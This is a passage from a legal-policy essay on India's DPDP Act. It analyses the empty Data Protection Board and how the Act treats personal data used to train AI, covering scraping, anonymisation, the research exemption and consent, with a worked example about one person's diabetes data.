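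The 2022 Bill went further by leaving the new Board's size and the selection and removal of its members to rules that the government would write. The government would also appoint the chief executive and assign the Board's functions. Bedi and Mohandas repeated the 2020 argument that a data regulator needs resources and a strong mandate, and that its rule-making and decisions on disputes must be independent of the executive branch.

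The Act fixed some of these problems. It lists the Board's functions and describes the Board as independent. The government can remove a member only on specified grounds, such as insolvency or abuse of position, and must hear the member first. But the Board cannot make regulations and has no general power to open an inquiry on its own initiative. It acts on breach reports, complaints, government references and court directions.

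The government appoints every member of the Data Protection Board. According to Bizz Buzz's *Govt begins process to appoint members for data protection board*, the committee that recommends a chairperson consists of the Cabinet Secretary, who heads it, the law secretary, the IT secretary and two outside experts, so officials have a majority. Nayak argues in his petition that this arrangement violates the separation of powers, because the Board will decide cases in which the government is likely to be a party.

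A regulator appointed by the government can still be independent, and the GDPR also allows such appointments. The length of the term may matter more. The GDPR requires terms of at least four years, and the 2019 Bill allowed up to five and barred reappointment. Under the Act, members serve two years and can be reappointed, according to the compliance site DPDP Wiki. A member who wants a second term will therefore soon need the approval of a government whose departments appear before the Board. Either side in a case can at least appeal the Board's decision to a tribunal.

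Sinha and colleagues had also proposed state-level authorities to handle local complaints and supervise local organisations, modelled on the state commissions that hear disputes under the Right to Information Act. The government instead chose a single Board with a chairperson and four members for the whole country. Online hearings reduce the problem of distance but not the number of cases. State bodies might not have done better, though. Jharkhand's information commission stopped hearing cases in 2020 because it had no commissioners.

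They also wanted the regulator to have gentler tools. One was informal guidance, modelled on a scheme at India's securities regulator that lets companies ask for non-binding advice on the law. Such guidance would suit a statute with phrases as vague as "as soon as it is reasonably practicable", but the Act does not provide for it. Another was the undertaking, a company's formal promise to fix a problem, which the UK's data regulator uses as an alternative to fines. Section 32 of the Act lets the Board accept undertakings and have them publicised, which also partly meets the proposal that the regulator name offenders.

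### A Board without members

Sinha and colleagues wanted a fixed date for setting up the regulator so that it would not sit idle like the Cyber Appellate Tribunal. The 2018 draft gave the government fifteen months from enactment to establish the regulator. Under that timetable, the DPDP Act's regulator would have been due by November 2024, but the government established it in November 2025.

Even that deadline would not have been enough, because the government established the Board by publishing a notice but appointed nobody to it. The old tribunal, by contrast, heard cases before it lost its chairperson. According to Hindustan Times, the ministry invited applications for the Board's chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026, giving applicants 30 days. The posts were still empty in mid-November, and no appointment has been reported since.

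The vacancies don't yet deprive anyone of a right under the Act, because the Board's power to hear complaints begins in May 2027. But they already affect litigants. Chaudhary describes a growing body of case law in which courts refer people to the Board. In one such case, described by the law firm Khurana & Khurana (2026), a petitioner went to the Madhya Pradesh High Court about changes to a social network's data protection procedures. The court directed the petitioner to the Board and asked the Board for a reasoned order, which it can't write because it has no members.

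If the posts are still empty in May 2027, the shopping app's customer could complain to the company, wait up to ninety days for an answer, and then file a complaint that nobody could decide. LiveLaw's *Compliance Without Court* (2026) points out that the Board also conducts inquiries and imposes the Act's penalties, so the company would face no fine in the meantime. The customer could not appeal either, because there would be no decision to appeal against. Bedi noted in 2020 that the GDPR lets people go to court if the regulator fails to handle a complaint or does not update them on it within three months. The Act has no such provision, and it bars civil courts from hearing matters that the Board has the power to decide.

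She could still petition a High Court, which might order the government to make the appointments or might send her back to the Board, as happened in Madhya Pradesh. Compensation would be harder to get. The Information Technology Act lets people claim it from a company whose careless security exposes their sensitive data, but the DPDP Act repeals that provision in May 2027 and offers no compensation in its place. Any fine the Board imposes will go to the government.

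## Personal data for training AI systems

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it about identifiable people. India has no separate data protection rules for AI training. Whether a developer needs permission depends mainly on where the data came from and what the developer is using it for. Several of Bedi's comments on the drafts are relevant to AI training, though they do not treat it as a separate topic.

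### The AI sandbox and anonymised data

The 2019 Bill required the proposed Data Protection Authority to create a "sandbox" for AI and other new technology. A regulatory sandbox lets companies test products under relaxed rules, usually on a limited number of customers. A company could apply if the Authority had certified its privacy-by-design policy. It could stay in the sandbox for up to three years in total, during which the Authority would relax the company's duties to state a specific purpose for using personal data, collect only what was necessary and delete it after use.

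Sinha and colleagues objected that sandboxes normally spare new firms costs such as capital requirements for banks, whereas this one would reduce the privacy of the people whose data the firms used. They called it constitutionally untenable to limit a fundamental right to foster innovation. That goes too far, since the lead judgment in *Puttaswamy* lists encouraging innovation among the state's legitimate aims. The objection is stronger as one about proportionality. The clause still required participants' consent, but people can hardly give informed consent to a use that the company no longer has to specify.

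The DPDP Act has no sandbox, but Anandan points to a looser, five-year power in section 17(5) that lets the government disapply any provision it chooses. The government could use it to free AI developers from the same duties without asking for participants' consent.

Sinha and colleagues opposed Clause 91 of the 2019 Bill, which covered government demands for anonymised data, partly because anonymisation often fails. Someone who knows a few facts about a person can sometimes find the one record that matches. Sinha and colleagues cited supposedly anonymous data that had revealed the home addresses of American taxi drivers and the health records of individual Australians.

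The Bill counted data as anonymised only if the process was irreversible, by a standard that the Authority would set. In the solo comparison of the Bill with the GDPR, Bedi wrote that the GDPR does not require irreversibility, which may be impossible to achieve. But Bedi was comparing the Bill's definition with the GDPR's definition of pseudonymisation, a different process that replaces names with codes that somebody can still reverse. The GDPR still protects pseudonymised data.

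The Act does not define anonymisation. Singh (2026) argues in *Consent That Was Never Asked* that a developer can therefore claim to have anonymised scraped data, and nobody has a standard to check the claim against. This is slightly overstated, because the Act covers any data about an identifiable person and so still applies to badly anonymised data. But the Act gives much less guidance than the European guidelines of July 2026 that Singh describes. Under those guidelines, the test is whether anyone could isolate one person's record, link records about the same person across datasets, or infer who the person is.

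Indian organisations may soon face this problem more often. On 31 October 2026 the IT ministry launched a handbook on its Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture for AI training, according to *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The framework is meant to widen access to good datasets while protecting privacy, intellectual property and institutional control, according to *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (Webindia123, 2026). But a handbook cannot change the Act, so from May 2027 a hospital that shares identifiable records for training will need consent or another legal basis, whatever framework it uses.

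### Notice of automated decisions

The GDPR requires companies to tell people about automated decision-making, including profiling. Bedi wrote in 2020 that people in India should have the same right, and Sinha and colleagues agreed. The Srikrishna committee had left it out, reasoning that people could already seek a legal remedy for harm. The CIS authors replied that people should be able to claim the right directly from the company, without adding to the regulator's work. A simpler reply is that someone who doesn't know that software rejected her loan application has no reason to challenge the software.

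The Act does not include this right. In its notice, a bank must tell an applicant that it will use her data to assess her application, but it need not say that a model will make the decision. Section 8(3) does require a company to ensure that the data it is likely to use for a decision about someone is complete, accurate and consistent. This would help an applicant whose income the bank had recorded wrongly, but not one whose correct postcode the model treats as a sign of bad credit.

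### The research exemption

The 2018 draft let the regulator exempt research from most duties, but researchers still had to process data fairly, keep it secure and carry out impact assessments. The 2019 Bill removed those requirements. It kept other conditions for the exemption, including that the research could not be done with anonymised data, that researchers removed identifying details, and that the work did not risk significant harm. Sinha and colleagues wanted the 2018 version back.

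Section 17(2)(b) of the Act is simpler and broader. It exempts processing necessary for research, archiving or statistics from the entire Act, as long as nobody uses the data to take a decision specific to a data principal and the processing meets standards set by the government. No regulator has to approve the project, so organisations decide for themselves whether they qualify.

In their 2025 comments for the Centre for Internet and Society, Bedi and her four co-authors called draft Rule 15, which implemented the exemption, "vague and subject to mischief". They worried that a research laboratory set up by a company such as Google or Meta could claim the exemption for work that only the company would see or use. They suggested further conditions, such as requiring the research to serve the public interest and its results to be made public.

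The final version, Rule 16, adopts neither condition. It still covers processing "necessary for research, archiving or statistical purposes" that follows the standards in the Second Schedule. These include using only necessary data, securing it and keeping it no longer than the purpose requires. The standards do not define research or distinguish universities from companies.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI* lists the research exemption among the provisions that could help developers. How much it helps depends on what counts as research. Comparing two training methods is research in the ordinary sense of the word, but training the next version of a commercial chatbot is less clearly research, and a company may do both at once.

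The condition about decisions is also unclear. A lender that trains a credit model on past borrowers' records may make no further decisions about those borrowers, but it will use the model to make decisions about individual applicants.

The conditions Bedi and her co-authors proposed would exclude secret product development, but a company could still publish a short paper and keep the model to itself. Someone would also have to judge what is in the public interest. Corporate ownership is not a good reason to refuse the exemption, and the GDPR's recitals count privately funded work as scientific research. But the GDPR leaves most of its duties in place for researchers. Restoring the duties in the 2018 draft, as Sinha and colleagues asked, might protect people better than a rule on publication.

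### Publicly available data

Developers collect much of their training text by scraping, which means using software to copy web pages automatically. Section 3(c)(ii) excludes personal data from the Act if the person it describes has made it public, or if Indian law required someone else to publish it. The Act gives the example of a blogger who puts her personal data on social media. The Act doesn't require anyone who uses such data to give the person notice, ask for consent or keep the data secure.

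Earlier drafts did not go as far. The 2019 Bill included publicly available data in a list of purposes for which the regulator could waive consent, after weighing people's rights and setting safeguards. Sinha and colleagues wanted other purposes removed from the list, but not this one. The 2022 Bill relied on deemed consent for such data. The digital rights group Access Now objected in its *Submission on India’s draft Digital Data Protection Bill 2022* that this could cover information someone had obtained offline without consent and then published online.

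Bedi and Mohandas did not discuss public data in their Centre for Internet & Society comments on the 2022 Bill (2022). The 2025 comments don't mention section 3(c)(ii) either, and Bedi does not appear to have addressed it elsewhere.

Some lawyers think the section leaves developers almost completely free to train on public data. The law firm JSA (2024) wrote that it allows "unrestricted use" of such data for training, including by scraping. The International Bar Association's *Building AI strategies according to India’s new data framework* likewise treats datasets scraped from public web pages and social media profiles as outside the Act.

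These summaries are broader than the section, which depends on who published the data as well as whether anyone can see it. A public page may contain a leaked list of phone numbers or a photo of someone who never agreed to appear there, and the section excludes neither from the Act. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva more carefully advises companies not to assume that a dataset is outside the Act just because it is publicly accessible.

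Ministers have taken the opposite position. In February 2025, the junior minister Jitin Prasada told the upper house of Parliament in a written answer that organisations scraping publicly available user data must comply with the Act, including by obtaining consent (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, *Web Scraping for Training AI Models*, 2025). He had given a similar answer in August 2024. In December 2025, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the lower house that the Act covers AI apps and models and that anyone using personal data would have to get consent, according to The Tribune's *AI apps, AI models covered under latest personal data protection law*.

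According to Law School Policy Review (2026), Prasada's position "sits uneasily with the plain text" of the section. It cannot be right about the blogger in the Act's example, and a minister's answer does not override a statute. But it is more plausible for data that other people have published about someone.

Prasada also relied on section 43 of the Information Technology Act, which penalises unauthorised access to computer systems. The lawyer Ayush Sahay, in IAPP's *Scraping public data in India*, replies that this section does not deal with pages anyone can open. Many websites forbid scraping in their terms of use or in a file of instructions for automated visitors. Indian courts have not yet decided whether such restrictions are enforceable, according to Law.asia's *Legality of data scraping under Indian law*. Copyright may be another obstacle, since Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence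 2026* (2026) says Indian law is unsettled on using protected works for training.

In August 2025, the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI) asked the government to amend the Act so that developers could use publicly available personal data for training. It argued that restrictions would burden AI companies and slow technological progress. Inc42's *IAMAI Flags Concerns Over DPDP Act Clause Impacting AI Model Training* reports that Reliance Jio and Culver Max Entertainment disagreed with the association.

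As an interim measure, IAMAI suggested exempting companies that process personal data "solely for training or fine-tuning of AI models", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *Allow Publicly Available Personal Data For AI Use*. Read literally, this would exempt training on private messages as well as public data, because the exemption depends on the purpose of the processing and not on the source of the data. The government is not known to have accepted either request.

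There is a reasonable case for letting developers use public text. Sahay describes a research group that wanted to build a multilingual model from parliamentary debates and other public sources. Sahay argues that asking everyone in such a collection for consent would be unworkable, and that only large firms could afford to build models without cheap public data.

But people who post in public may not expect what a model can do with their posts. Singh argues that consent to being seen is not consent to being "harvested", because a company can combine scattered posts to infer someone's politics, health or daily movements. Singh gives the example of Muse Image, a Meta tool that let anyone generate pictures of a person from that person's public Instagram photos. Meta withdrew the feature after three days in July 2026. I-CONnect Blog's *Looking Beyond Individual Privacy* raises a concern similar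 to Singh's about mass scraping.

The European Data Protection Board took a stricter position than India that month. Singh reports that its new guidelines apply the GDPR in full to scraping personal data for generative AI, even when the data is public. For India, Singh proposes starting with transparency instead of consent. Large developers would publish a summary of their training sources, people could register objections through India's Data Protection Board, and academic and non-commercial projects would have lighter duties. This seems more practical than the ministers' position, because a developer can describe its sources without contacting millions of people. Objections would be harder to handle, since the developer would have to find one person's posts in an enormous dataset.

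Some foreign developers may fall outside the Act whatever Parliament does about public data. The 2019 Bill covered companies abroad that profiled people in India, but the Act covers processing abroad only if it is connected with offering goods or services to people in India. JSA notes that a company could therefore profile people in India from abroad to train a model and stay outside the law if it never offered the resulting system in India.

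### Significant data fiduciaries

Large AI developers could face extra duties if the government designates them significant data fiduciaries. Under section 10 of the Act, the government considers factors such as the volume and sensitivity of the data and the risk to people's rights. The 2019 Bill also listed the use of new technologies as a factor, but the Act does not.

In their 2025 comments, Bedi and her co-authors complained that the draft Rules did not specify who would be designated, which left smaller organisations unsure whether to prepare. The draft also did not specify how detailed the yearly impact assessment should be or what kind of audit a company needed. They warned that without such guidance, companies could use the assessment for "whitewashing" instead of fixing their practices.

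The final Rule 13 adds little on these points, though the 2026 order described by India Briefing clarifies the audit duty. Section 10 does require an impact assessment to cover people's rights, the purpose of the processing, and how the company assesses and manages the risks.

The 2019 Bill was more demanding. It would have barred a significant data fiduciary from starting large-scale profiling or other risky processing until it had completed an assessment, and the Authority could then have ordered it to stop. Auditors registered with the Authority would have checked the company's notices, security and response to breaches. The timing of assessments matters for AI because a developer may finish training a model months before its next yearly assessment, and deleting a record from the dataset after training does not remove what the model learned from it.

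Rule 13 also requires these companies to check that their technical measures, including algorithmic software, are unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The rule refers to software for activities such as hosting, displaying, storing and sharing personal data, but does not mention training. A developer would probably have to check whether its chatbot reveals private information to other users, but it is less clear that the developer would have to examine how it trained the model.

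### One fact from three sources

Suppose the Act is fully in force and a company is training a chatbot on web pages and its users' conversations. Meera has diabetes. She has mentioned it in a public post, her cousin has mentioned it in another, and she has asked the chatbot about her insulin.

Meera's own post falls outside the Act, so the company needs neither her consent nor the research exemption to use it. The ministers' interpretation, however, would require consent. The conditions proposed in the 2025 comments would make no difference, because they apply only to companies that rely on the research exemption. Section 3(c)(ii) does not specify whether the company's copy comes under the Act if Meera later deletes the post.

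Her cousin's post is different because Meera did not publish it and no law required him to. Unless she got him to post it, the company needs her consent and probably has no practical way to ask for it. None of the Act's legitimate uses seems to fit, so the company must leave the post out or claim it is doing research. A laboratory studying how models learn medical language might qualify under the current rule. Under the CIS conditions, it would also have to publish its results and show that the work served the public interest.

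The chat log is private, so the exclusion for public data does not apply. Meera typed her question to get an answer, and her consent to that does not cover training. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) likewise says that AI companies will need consent for data obtained from users. If Meera agrees to training and later withdraws her consent, the company must stop using the log and generally erase it. The Act does not specify whether the company must also retrain a model already trained on it.

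The research exemption could remove the need for consent even for the chat log, and the CIS conditions would matter most here. Under those conditions, a company that used private conversations to improve its product and published nothing could no longer claim the exemption, so it would have to ask Meera. Under the current rule, a company that relies on the exemption does not have to tell her, so she might never find out. If she did find out and complained, the Board, which still has no members, would have to decide whether the company's work was really research.
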